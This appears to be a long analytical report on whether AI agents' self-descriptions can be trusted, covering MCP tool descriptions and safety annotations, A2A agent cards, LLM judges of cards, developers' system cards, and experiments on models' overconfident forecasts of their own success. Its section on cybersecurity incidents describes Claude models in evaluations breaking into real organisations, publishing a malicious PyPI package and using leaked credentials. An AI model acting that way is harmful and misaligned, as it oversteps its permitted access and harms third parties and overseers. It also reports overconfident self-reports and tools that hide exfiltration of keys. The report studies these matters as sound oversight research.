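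The 183 servers with three or more flagged tools make up 8% of the servers but account for 60% of the flagged tools. On servers with more than one flagged tool, about two thirds of those tools have the server's most common type of fault. One bad description is therefore a good reason to distrust the others on the same server. Shi and colleagues suggest that the faults cluster because developers reuse templates and documentation habits.

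Overclaiming was the most common fault, at 35.4% of the flagged tools. Developers may overclaim to make their tools sound capable, or they may describe a feature before building it and never finish. Undeclared side effects made up 24.8% of the flagged tools, or nearly 3% of all tools with a description. The real share of tools with undeclared side effects is probably higher, because each tool was counted only under its main fault.

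The ranking of faults depends partly on how researchers define them. *From Docs to Descriptions* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined a March 2025 collection of 10,831 MCP servers. It found 572 cases where the description mentioned behaviour that the code lacked, and 931 where the description left out behaviour. Wrong explanations of a tool's inputs were far more common than either, with 3,449 cases. The study used GPT-4o-mini to classify the faults, a much weaker model than the one Shi and colleagues used, so their later ranking is probably more reliable. Both studies still found many inaccurate descriptions.

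The real cases that Shi and colleagues publish range from silly to dangerous:

- A tool described as a local weather forecast looked up exchange rates.
- A tool for converting PDF files, described as local, uploaded each file to an outside service.
- An "echo" tool, described as repeating a message, added a secret key from the server's settings to its reply.
- A trading tool's description promised that the user would have to approve each order, but the code sent orders straight to the exchange.

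A caller would notice the first at once, but the others could go unnoticed for a long time because the user still gets the converted file, the echoed message or the completed trade.

### Safety annotations

MCP's four optional annotations give developers a standard way to warn about side effects, but many developers leave them out. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (Afsar, 2026) reports on 400 servers drawn at random from 7,258 entries in the official registry, all active packages that users install and run on their own computers. Afsar tried to start each server once, without repairing anything or supplying credentials. Only 195 worked. Another 150 failed to complete the opening exchange of messages, 53 needed credentials, and 2 packages were unavailable. Some of the failures may have been temporary, but a newcomer could not get a large share of these servers to run.

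Of the 2,766 tools on the working servers, 1,626 (58.8%) had no annotations. Developers seem to decide whether to annotate tools for a whole server at once. Of the 194 servers with tools, 72 had annotations on every tool and the other 122 had none. In a hand-picked set of reference and popular servers, only 41.5% of tools lacked annotations, so studies of well-known servers underestimate how often annotations are missing.

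Other samples give very different rates. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, collected the declarations of 98,291 tools on remote servers and found that 26.0% had no annotations. But a single publisher had supplied 45% of those tools and filled in all four hints on every one. Without that publisher, the figure was 47.2%. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) reports that only 325 of 1,856 tools from GitHub projects had annotations, which leaves 82% without.

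Publishers may also fill in hints without much thought. In Trofimov and Novikov's data, 39.9% of all tools had the same four hint values, mostly because of one publisher's template. Publishers marked only 3.1% of tools as able to destroy something.

The Model Context Protocol specification allows clients to rely on annotations only from servers they trust, and each client decides which servers those are. The protocol's maintainers wrote on its blog that, in practice, most clients treat a server as trusted once the user installs it. In those clients, a user who installs a server after reading a one-line description unknowingly marks its annotations as trusted.

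There is little research on whether the annotations are accurate. The closest measurement is in *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which sampled 1,000 server repositories from the official registry. Two language models read the code of selected tools and judged whether each could do something hard to undo, and a third model settled disagreements. This gave a sample of 269 destructive tools. Yao and colleagues estimated that about 5.4% of these would run without approval even if every application asked the user before running any tool not marked as read-only or non-destructive. The developers of those tools had marked them as safe and had not built in a confirmation step. That estimate covers tools that a search program had picked out as possibly destructive. Adding an estimate for destructive tools that the program had missed raised the figure to at least 10.6%.

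Roughly 5–10% of destructive tools, then, seem to have a reassuring label that they should not have. Some of these labels may be defensible. Yao and colleagues count sending a message or moving money as destructive, while MCP's hint distinguishes destructive changes from additive ones, so a developer could honestly mark an email tool as non-destructive. When human annotators checked 60 tools, they also found that a few actions the models had classified as destructive were reversible or harmless.

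For most software, these labels currently make no difference. Yao and colleagues traced how 41 open-source applications and development kits handle tool calls. By default, 32 have no approval step, and in 39 a "destructive" label changed nothing. In a live test with a tool marked as destructive, five of seven programs deleted a note without asking for approval. But a false label matters in the few programs that act on labels. VS Code, for example, normally asks for approval before a tool call but skips this step if the tool is marked read-only.

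Missing annotations would do little harm if applications assumed the worst, as they are meant to under MCP's defaults, but users would be interrupted more often. Yao and colleagues looked at tools that the search program had flagged but turned out not to be destructive. Under cautious defaults, applications would ask the user about 82.6% of these tools, up from 32.5% now. Users who have to approve that many harmless calls may stop reading the prompts.

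### What the text of an agent card gives away

Researchers who study A2A agents usually cannot read the agents' code, so they look for warning signs in the cards. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues requested a card from the standard address on 36.1 million domains and found 310 valid ones. This count leaves out cards that companies share only through private registries or direct configuration.

Two people independently labelled each card as benign, suspicious or malicious, and agreed on 300 of the 310. All ten disagreements were about whether a card was benign or suspicious. After discussion, they settled on 282 benign, 27 suspicious and 1 malicious. The malicious card probably belongs to Einstein, the self-promoting cryptocurrency agent, since the researchers use it as their example of a card correctly labelled malicious by the models they used as judges.

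The annotators judged only the text of the cards and never called an agent. Their criteria treated exaggerated or unsupported claims of performance as a possible sign of manipulation. A truthful claim of "94% accuracy" could therefore look suspicious if the provider gave no source, while "summarises contract clauses" would look benign even if the agent did it badly. The 282 benign labels mean that the cards contain nothing that looks like manipulation, but they are not evidence that the agents can do what the cards promise.

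Guirao Aguilera and colleagues then had nine language models judge the same cards. They grouped the 28 suspicious and malicious cards together as untrusted.

| Judge | Untrusted cards caught (of 28) | Benign cards flagged (of 282) | Share of alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 23 | 2 | 92% |
| GPT-5.5 | 25 | 14 | 64% |
| Mistral Nemo | 27 | 42 | 39% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 24 | 48 | 33% |
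| Claude Opus 4.8 | 27 | 73 | 27% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 28 | 80 | 26% |
| Llama 3.1 | 27 | 124 | 18% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28 | 129 | 18% |
| Phi-4 | 28 | 131 | 18% |

GPT-5.5 had the highest overall accuracy, at 94.5%. It caught 89% of the untrusted cards and wrongly flagged only 5% of the benign ones, yet more than a third of its alarms were false. This happens because there were ten times as many benign cards as untrusted ones, so even a small error rate on the benign cards produced many false alarms. If b is the share of untrusted cards, r the share of those that the judge catches and f the share of benign cards that it wrongly flags, then

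share of alarms that are right = rb / (rb + f(1 − b)).

For GPT-5.5, r is 0.89 and f is 0.05. With b at 9%, as in the survey, 64% of its alarms are correct. With the same r and f, about 15% of its alarms would be correct if only 1% of cards were untrusted, and fewer than 2% if one card in a thousand were.

Tests on artificial collections can hide this problem. The researchers also made ten manipulated versions of each of 60 benign cards, for a collection of 600 manipulated cards and 60 untouched ones. GPT-5.5 flagged 97% of the manipulated cards and one untouched card, so more than 99% of the cards it flagged were manipulated. Part of the improvement comes from lower error rates, but most of it comes from the collection having ten manipulated cards for every untouched one.

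Overall accuracy can mislead in a similar way. A program that called every card benign would have caught none of the untrusted cards, yet it would have matched the human labels on 91% of all cards. Seven of the nine judges had lower accuracy than that, even though all nine caught most of the untrusted cards.

The harm from false alarms depends on who acts on them. A planner choosing among 20 suitable contract agents loses little by skipping one that a judge has wrongly flagged, though the honest provider loses the work. Skipping flagged agents may also keep the planner from sending confidential contracts to a bad one. A registry that removed every flagged card would harm the honest provider much more, so it would need a person to review the alarms first.

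### How far wording changes the choice

Inaccurate descriptions do more damage because the way a description is written influences which tools models call. Wang and colleagues assembled ten groups of five real MCP servers, with all five in a group doing the same job, such as managing files. In each group they rewrote one server's description to be clearer, more complete and more accurate, and left the other four unchanged. They gave the tools random identifiers so that familiar names could not influence the result. GPT-4o-mini then chose a server for each of 1,000 requests.

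The model chose the server with the rewritten description 72% of the time, compared with the 20% expected by chance among five equal candidates. The share ranged from 65% to 81% across the ten groups. It was 78% for brief, vague requests and 68% for detailed ones, probably because a detailed request gives the model more to match against every description. The server may have been chosen more or less than 20% of the time under its old description, so the experiment does not measure exactly how much the rewriting added.

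A second experiment varied one quality of the description at a time:

| Quality of the description | Chosen when poor | Chosen when good |
|---|---|---|
| Clear about the tool's purpose and when to use it | 6.2% | 17.8% |
| Accurate about the tool's behaviour and inputs | 7.1% | 15.9% |
| Complete | 8.4% | 14.3% |
| Concise | 9.1% | 10.6% |

The model did not have access to the code, so it could not tell which description was accurate and could respond only to the wording. A precise but false description might have influenced it just as much. Faghih and colleagues got a shift of similar size from a promotional sentence that contained no information about the tool.

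Better-written descriptions are still useful, because a model that understands what a tool is for is less likely to call the wrong one, and Wang and colleagues' rewritten descriptions were meant to match the code. But a relying party cannot treat a model's choice of tool as a sign of the tool's quality, because that choice may depend largely on how the description is worded. Both experiments used models that are now old, and newer ones may weigh descriptions differently.

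### Honest mistakes, malice and hidden code

None of these comparisons reveals why a description is wrong, but much of the evidence points to carelessness. It is hard to see what anyone would gain by passing off an exchange-rate tool as a weather forecast, and the many blank descriptions benefit nobody. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), a census of 21,643 MCP servers, similarly attributes most of the serious security weaknesses it found to unsafe default settings rather than sophisticated attacks. But the same code can result from carelessness or deliberate deception. The developer of the echo tool may have left in a line from testing or may have wanted to collect keys.

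Researchers have found little clear malice so far. Annotators labelled one card in 310 malicious, about 0.3%, though with so few cards the true share could be as high as 1.8%. The count also includes only malice visible in the text. An attacker who wants to receive confidential contracts has good reason to publish an unremarkable, plausible card, and the annotators would have labelled it benign.

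Comparing descriptions with code works only where outsiders can read the code, which is true of a shrinking share of servers. Afsar counted 24,135 servers in the official registry in August 2026 and found that 49.7% were available only as remote services, up from 42.6% five and a half weeks earlier. Operators of remote services do not have to publish their code, and even when they do, callers cannot tell whether the published version is the one running.

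A comparison also holds only for the moment it was made. According to *Same Name, Different Server*, half of the servers with more than one version had changed what they advertised, two in five silently, and 370 had moved to a different host under the same name. Changes to the short descriptions in the registry seem to be much rarer. Afsar cites a study by Bharti that followed 19,099 servers for 89 days and found that only 8.6% of their descriptions changed. An accurate description can become wrong if a server's tools change but its registry entry doesn't.

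Even complete and current code would not answer the main question about an agent built on a language model, which is how often its output is right. The code of Harrow's contract agent might show that it sends each clause to a model and returns the reply. That would confirm that the agent attempts summaries, and it could reveal whether Harrow keeps a copy of the contracts. But the accuracy of the summaries depends on what the model does with each clause, which a reader cannot see in the code.

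## What developers' model cards and system cards disclose

The planner has to rely on the company that trained the contract agent's model to learn how that model tends to behave. The company usually publishes its own account of this in a model card or system card.

### From two pages to two hundred

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). They had in mind models with one narrow job, such as detecting smiles in photographs. A one- or two-page card would give the model's purpose, the data behind it and its error rates for different groups of people. The AI Downside's *What an AI Model Card Actually Tells You* (2026) traces the idea to labels on food and electronics.

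Many developers left out the parts of model cards that a cautious user needs most. *What's Documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) analysed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Developers filled in the section on training most often, and the sections on limitations, evaluation and environmental impact least often. The study did not check whether what developers wrote was true.

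A two-page card is too short to cover the many uses of a general-purpose model. The largest developers now publish system cards, which also cover the instructions and filters around the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, is more than 200 pages long. Both names refer to the same model. Fable is open to everyone and has extra filters against dangerous requests in biology and cybersecurity. In Mythos, some of these filters are relaxed for vetted organisations.

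### What one card contains

The card gives results for more than 30 capability benchmarks, of which the one for legal agents is closest to Harrow's business.

The disclosed limits are more specific than anything on an agent card. When answering factual questions from memory, the model declines less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, so it gives more right answers and more wrong ones. It is also more willing than recent Claude models to assert something false on an operator's instructions if the falsehood seems fairly harmless. This matters for self-reports because an operator could instruct an agent built on this model to exaggerate its record, though Anthropic does not report testing whether the model would comply.

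Anthropic tested the model's refusals both without added instructions, as developers access it through a programming interface (API), and with the instructions it receives on claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service.

| Test | Bare model | With claude.ai's instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Single harmful requests answered without helping | 94.67% | 99.53% |
| Single harmless requests refused | 0% | 0.34% |
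| Child-safety conversations handled well throughout | 84% | 100% |
| Self-harm conversations handled well throughout | 60% | 94% |

The single requests covered 16 policy areas in seven languages. The model gave harmful answers to 5.33% of the harmful requests on its own and to 0.47% with claude.ai's added instructions, which cut the failure rate by a factor of eleven. In one case the model declined to name a drug dose but explained how to inject more safely, and Anthropic's strict grading counted such procedural detail as a failure.

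Neither column describes Harrow's agent, which runs on the API with Harrow's instructions, and those might make the model more or less careful. Anthropic also ran these tests without the filters and monitoring it uses in production, so real users may see fewer harmful answers than the table suggests. The harmless requests dealt with sensitive subjects, so a refusal rate of 0% doesn't guarantee that the agent will summarise a clause about an ongoing lawsuit.

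The card also includes results that make the new model look worse. The bare Mythos 5 had answered 97.09% of the same harmful requests safely. But Anthropic's staff ran most of the tests and decided which ones to publish.

Even a careful card goes out of date quickly. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the successor ten weeks after the September card. A card can also change without a new model. Two days after publishing its June system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic corrected the model's name on figures in three sections and the setting at which the model had done best on one benchmark. A relying party therefore needs to know which version of the model an agent uses, but an A2A card has no field for the underlying model.

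### Measurements, judgements and intentions

Some statements in the card are measurements, such as "94.67% of responses were harmless", which someone with the same prompts and grading rules could repeat. Other statements are judgements that no test produces directly. For example, Anthropic now rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour as "low rather than very low". Outsiders can reach a different judgement from the same evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, disputed Anthropic's assessment of autonomy risks in the November card.

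Developers also publish what they want their models to do. Anthropic trains Claude to follow a document it calls a constitution. OpenAI has the Model Spec, and *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026) describes its October revision. The new version sets out five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI removed much of the detailed guidance on style, reasoning that more capable models need judgement in situations the instructions don't cover.

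That reasoning may well be right, but the change makes the document harder to use as a declaration. Anyone can test whether a model follows a formatting rule, but two reasonable people could disagree about whether a reply showed care. A Model Spec is also closer to a promise about how OpenAI will train its models than to a fact about any one of them, and training may not produce the intended behavior.

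*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measured how closely models follow their developers' published guidelines. The study broke the guidelines into more than 100 statements, generated prompts to test each one, and used language models to judge the replies, including models from the developer under test. Across 16 models from six developers, it found compliance gaps of up to 20%. Using a developer's own models as judges sets a low bar, since the developer has little basis for claiming that the judge misunderstood its rules. The study predates the October revision, so current models may comply better or worse with the current text.

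For the contract agent, a sentence such as "the model should say when it is unsure" is useful mainly for deciding what to test. The planner still needs to know how often the model flags an ambiguous clause.

### How much developers disclose

The September card is far from typical of what ag, developers publish. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined 30 widely used agents as they stood on 31 December 2025. From 95 candidates, they chose general-purpose agents that the public could use and that either attracted wide interest or came from a major company. Seven specialists filled in 45 fields for each agent, using only public sources and corrections from the developers, and did not test the agents.

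Developers had published nothing for 227 of the 1,350 fields (17%). But among the 240 fields on safety, evaluation and social impact, 135 were empty (56%).

| Public information | Agents, of 30 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Results on capability benchmarks | 9 | 30% |
| A system card for the agent itself | 4 | 13% |
| No internal safety results | 25 | 83% |
| Documented testing by a third party | 3 | 10% |
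| No information on third-party testing | 23 | 77% |

The four agents with their own system cards were ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. One of the index's case studies counts only ChatGPT Agent and Gemini, so the researchers may have applied the definition unevenly. On either count, most developers rely on the underlying model's card or have no card at all. The AI Agent Index's *Further Details* adds that 13 of the agents worked at the highest levels of autonomy, and that only those four had a published safety evaluation of the agent as a whole.

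The index counted only information about the agent and ignored cards for the model inside it. This is strict but sensible, because planning, memory and tools can all change how a model behaves. Responsibility for HubSpot's Breeze agents is divided among OpenAI, which supplies the model; HubSpot, which supplies the platform; and the customer, who fills in a template and decides what the agent may do. HubSpot cannot foresee every use, and customers have no way to inspect the model. HubSpot commissioned a security test from an outside firm but published neither the method nor the results.

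A specialised agent such as Harrow's would not have qualified for the index. Small operators have less money for testing than OpenAI or HubSpot, so the average contract agent in a registry probably has even less documentation than these 30.

Model developers disclose more, but they seem to be getting less open. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each covering one piece of information that a developer could make public. The average score was about 41, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 2023 average of 37. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

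Part of that fall comes from changes in measurement. The researchers rewrote the indicators for 2025, added companies, and collected the information themselves for six companies, whereas in 2024 every company had prepared its own report. Stanford HAI, the university institute that summarized the results, also cautions about the new criteria when it cites Meta's drop from 60 to 31. But some companies did become less open. AI21 Labs published its training compute and energy use in 2024 and withheld both in 2025.

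The most important gap for claims about capability is in what companies disclose about their tests. A model can score well on a benchmark because its training data contained the questions, and none of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests. A high score on a legal benchmark could therefore partly reflect memorization, and the planner could not tell how much. Many of the companies also gave too little detail for outsiders to repeat their evaluations.

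A developer earns a point on the index for disclosing a fact, whether flattering or not, so its score does not show whether its statements are true. The scores do offer some evidence about companies' incentives to disclose. The three highest scorers all sell mainly to businesses, whose purchasing departments can insist on documentation. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that these companies want to avoid a conspicuously low rank but gain little from a high one.

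### When a card missed something

When Anthropic launched Mythos 5 in June 2026, it said the model's level of misaligned behaviour was low and similar to that of an earlier model, Opus 4.8. The system card also described the two as roughly comparable. Seven weeks later, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during tests. It added a fourth incident in September.

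All four happened in exercises from one outside supplier, in which a model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a secret. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. Mythos 5 went furthest, publishing a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.

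At first Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had written in their reasoning that everything was a simulation. In September, Anthropic withdrew that explanation in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), writing that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on their own statements. Its staff had replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with clearer evidence that the internet was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

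Anthropic then built a simulated version of the exercise and ran several models through it. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, and Opus 4.8 did so in 39%. These rates are a poor guide to ordinary use, because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour and any model that concluded the situation was fake was right. Anthropic also warns against reading much into the exact ranking, but a gap of 43 percentage points is hard to reconcile with the description "roughly comparable".

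Both statements could be accurate, because the June comparison summarised behaviour over many situations, and two models with the same average can differ greatly in one of them. Before the incidents, Anthropic had never tested models on a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and gave some signs of being simulated and others of being real. A relying party whose task is unlike anything in the developer's tests should therefore treat a good average as weak evidence.

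### Statements against the developer's interest

Anthropic's report that its new model had attacked strangers' computers is more credible than its statement that the model is well behaved, because the company had an obvious reason to praise the model and little obvious reason to report the attacks. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a caller is 50% confident that a model rarely misbehaves seriously. If the developer would publish that claim 95% of the time when it is true and 60% of the time when it is false, reading it raises the caller's confidence only to 61%. If the developer would disclose a real break-in half the time and invent one once in a thousand times, a disclosure is 500 times as likely when the break-in happened as when it didn't.

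Only the damaging statements deserve the extra credence. The September assessment also contains reassuring claims that such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, that newer models do better, and that Anthropic's production filters would have blocked the three main incidents. Some of these claims come with data, but Anthropic benefits if readers believe them, so they deserve the same scrutiny as any other favourable claim. The same distinction applies to OpenAI's documents for GPT-6 Astra. They include the unwelcome finding that the model is harder to monitor than its predecessor, along with the favourable finding of about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour in a simulation of over 54,000 internal tasks.

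Anthropic's damaging statements about the break-ins were not entirely against its interest. Some of the facts might have come out anyway, because Anthropic had to notify the victims and OpenAI had disclosed a similar break-out by its own models nine days before Anthropic's first report. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported a separate incident with Mythos 5 on 4 August. Publishing first lets a company explain events in its own words. Anthropic also cites the incidents to support its view that the industry should slow down development of the most advanced models. The break-ins are no less real, but Anthropic's candor about them is weaker evidence that it would be equally candid about everything else.

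Anthropic also chose which transcripts to search. Its first search covered about 141,000 and missed some in which a model had internet access, which is why an incident from January became public only in September. The second covered about 481 million, of which a simple scan selected 9.2 million for Claude to read more closely. Anthropic found no other case of similar or worse severity, but it set the severity threshold itself. It published the full transcript of the Mythos 5 incident, which lets others challenge its interpretation of that incident, and has agreed to an outside investigation by the research organisation METR.

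### What a false document can cost

A developer that publishes a false card may lose customers if they find out. It may also break the law.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a ban on deceptive business practices. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decision, even if the company did not intend to mislead them. The FTC also expects a company to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. This rule covers operators who are sincerely wrong, whom Mittal's penalties for knowing exaggeration would not deter. If Harrow writes "accurately" on its agent card without having tested the agent, its honest belief in the claim would be a weak defence.

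In 2025 the FTC alleged that Workado had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate, when independent testing on general-purpose text had found 53%. The resulting order barred Workado from making such claims without reliable evidence.

The FTC has subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) reports that the agency later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. A subpoena is a request for evidence, not a finding of deception. But both companies had volunteered accounts of their incidents, and other developers may conclude that it is safer to publish less. A regulator that wants candour therefore has to make concealment riskier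 for developers than disclosure.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act forbids developers of the most advanced models to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from those models. Large developers face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The Act exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so a developer that publishes an honest early account and later corrects it has some protection.

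The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, including test results, for regulators. They must also explain the model's capabilities and limits to companies that build on it, and publish a summary of the training data. Some open-source models are exempt from some of these requirements. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their sale and impose fines, as The Next Web reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can fine developers for missing documents and for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to its requests for information.

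These duties fall on the company that trained the model. They should give Harrow better information from its supplier, but they do not require Harrow to pass any of it on to the planner. The Act does require providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to tell customers how accurate a system is and when it is likely to fail. The EU has postponed the high-risk requirements to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Summarising supplier contracts is probably not a high-risk use, so Harrow could leave its error rate off the card even after the requirements take effect.

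## Experiments on whether models can predict their own success and refusals

The planner can ask the agent whether it will misread a particular lease, since neither Harrow's agent card nor the documents of the company that trained its model contain that information. The agent might answer that it is 90% sure of summarising the lease correctly, or that it would decline because the tenant is suing the landlord. Researchers check such self-reports by collecting many forecasts, running the same tasks and comparing the forecasts with the results.

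### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. A well-calibrated agent succeeds on about 70% of the jobs to which it gives a 70% chance of success. Discrimination is the ability to tell the jobs the agent will succeed on from those it will fail, whatever its average confidence. An agent can be well calibrated but discriminate poorly, or the reverse.

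Suppose agents A and B each summarise ten leases and get five right. A puts its chance of success at 50% for every lease. B puts its chance at 97% for the five leases it will get right and 92% for the five it will get wrong. As before, the planner gains £20 from a good summary, loses £180 from a bad one and delegates only when the agent's stated chance of success is above 90%.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
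|---|---|---|
| Average forecast minus actual success rate | 0 points | 44.5 points |
| Discrimination (AUROC) | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Brier score | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| Planner's result if it believes the forecasts | £0 | −£800 |
| Planner's result if it knows each agent's record | £0 | +£100 |

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives 0.5, and ranking every success above every failure gives 1. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0, so lower is better. Many studies also report a calibration error. They group similar forecasts and average the gap between each group's average forecast and its actual success rate.

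A has the better Brier score, but B is more useful to a planner that has seen B's earlier work and knows that a 92% forecast from B means failure. A record of past results can correct bad calibration but not bad discrimination, because no rescaling will separate cases that received the same forecast. A planner using an agent for the first time has no such record and must use the forecasts uncorrected.

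### Forecasts before the work begins

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) tested Llama, GPT and Claude models on 1,140 short Python programming tasks. Each model read a task and estimated its percentage chance of solving it in one attempt. The instructions warned that failing after predicting success would be a very serious mistake. The researchers separately asked the model to write the program, and automatic tests checked whether it worked.

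Every model overestimated its success rate, though most were better than chance at predicting which tasks they would succeed at. More capable models were not generally less overconfident or better at telling these tasks apart from the ones they would fail. Only the Claude models improved with capability, and most of them were still worse at telling the tasks apart than several Llama and GPT models.

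Many current models work through a problem in hidden text before they answer. The researchers switched this off because a model could otherwise have solved the whole task before giving its forecast. The results may therefore understate what the same models can do in ordinary use.

### Nine contracts at a dollar each

Barkan and colleagues then offered each model nine programming contracts in a row. An accepted contract paid $1 if the program worked and cost $1 if it didn't, while a declined contract paid nothing. Harrow, in the earlier example, gained under the same terms by admitting that its agent could not read scans.

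The researchers collected 271 tasks that all the original models had solved and 193 that all of them had failed. They drew on these to fill each of the 512 possible orders of nine solvable and unsolvable contracts, so a contract had a 50% chance of being solvable. If a model accepts a share h of the solvable contracts and a share f of the unsolvable ones, its expected profit per contract is

(h − f) / 2.

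A model that accepts every contract earns nothing on average, while one that perfectly predicts which contracts it can solve earns $0.50. A model that accepts 70% of the solvable contracts and 30% of the others earns $0.20.

Earlier contracts and their results stayed in the conversation, and the instructions described accepting a contract and failing as a sign of overconfidence. Even so, every model's average forecast was still above 50% at the ninth contract. GPT-4.1 accepted nearly as many contracts at the end as at the beginning and made roughly zero profit. Claude Sonnet 3.5 had cut its acceptances to about half by the fifth contract, and its profits rose. It had not become better at telling solvable contracts from unsolvable ones, but it could already do this to some extent, and it began to profit from that ability once it accepted fewer contracts.

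The models' decisions were consistent with their forecasts. For each level of accumulated profit, the researchers looked for the forecast that best separated accepted contracts from declined ones, and nearly all decisions fell on the expected side of it. They used these cut-offs to work out how each model weighed gains against losses. At the cut-off p, accepting and declining should be equally attractive, so the value u of having a profit of w satisfies

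p × u(w + 1) + (1 − p) × u(w − 1) = u(w).

Suppose a model with no profit yet has a cut-off of 60%. If we set u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1, then 0.6 + 0.4 × u(−1) = 0, so u(−1) = −1.5, which means that losing a dollar counts 1.5 times as much as gaining one. A model that maximised expected profit would have a cut-off of 50%. All the models were risk-averse in this way, which explains how a small drop in Sonnet 3.5's forecasts could produce a large drop in the contracts it accepted.

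A penalty for failure influences which jobs an agent accepts, but the agent still accepts too many because it overestimates its chance of success.

### Forecasts during and after the work

Barkan and colleagues also tested whether agents judge their chances of success better once they have started working on a problem. They used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that involve fixing real software faults, and 499 of the tasks ran properly. Ten OpenAI and Claude models could make up to 70 tool calls on each task and forecast their chance of success again after every call. This time, some of the models could reason before answering.

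All ten models were overconfident, and the Claude Sonnet models became more so as they worked. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they later solved, but it also rose slowly on tasks they later failed. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model tested, became much less overconfident. After submitting their work, four of the ten distinguished their successes from their failures significantly better than they had after the first call. The reasoning models did no better than the rest.

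Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, found that models' stated confidence predicted whether their answers were right much better at the end of long research tasks than earlier on. Five open-weight models searched the web for answers to 646 difficult questions, making eight attempts at each and stating their confidence at every step. Confidence at the last step separated right answers from wrong ones with an average AUROC of 0.85. The AUROC was no more than 0.60 halfway through and still below 0.70 after 90% of the steps.

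Li and colleagues attribute this to agents changing direction. In one example, the agent had to identify a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. It began with the ambassador clue at 70% confidence, and its confidence had fallen to 55% by the time it combined the clues. It then found the right man and finished at 95%. The 55% applied to an approach it was about to abandon. In one of the three sets of questions, 87% of attempts contained at least one such change. A caller that stopped every agent with low confidence at the halfway point would therefore often stop the wrong ones. Li and colleagues got better results by letting agents finish and then restarting those whose final confidence was low.

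Models find it hard to judge software work even when it is finished. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three models by having them write fixes for 100 difficult faults. New agents running the same models then estimated the chance of success, either from the task alone or after inspecting the finished fix. Some reviewers were told to look for bugs first. Each cell in the table gives the average forecast minus the actual success rate, in percentage points, followed by the AUROC.

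| Model and actual success rate | Before starting | Reviewing the fix | Hunting for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex, 35% | +35, 0.62 | +39, 0.58 | +26, 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, 22% | +77, 0.53 | +55, 0.51 | +40, 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 27% | +37, 0.64 | +34, 0.55 | +20, 0.64 |

Gemini predicted a 77% success rate after reviewing its own fixes, but the actual rate was 22%. Its forecasts before starting averaged 99%, so they could barely distinguish one task from another.

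All three models showed slightly worse discrimination after seeing the fix than before. With only 100 tasks, these differences could be due to chance, but Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible fix distracts the reviewer from how hard the task was. One task required knowing the exact name of a setting in the Chromium browser. Before starting, the agent named this as the main risk and gave itself a 45% chance of success. It raised its estimate to 82% after seeing tidy-looking code, but the fix failed.

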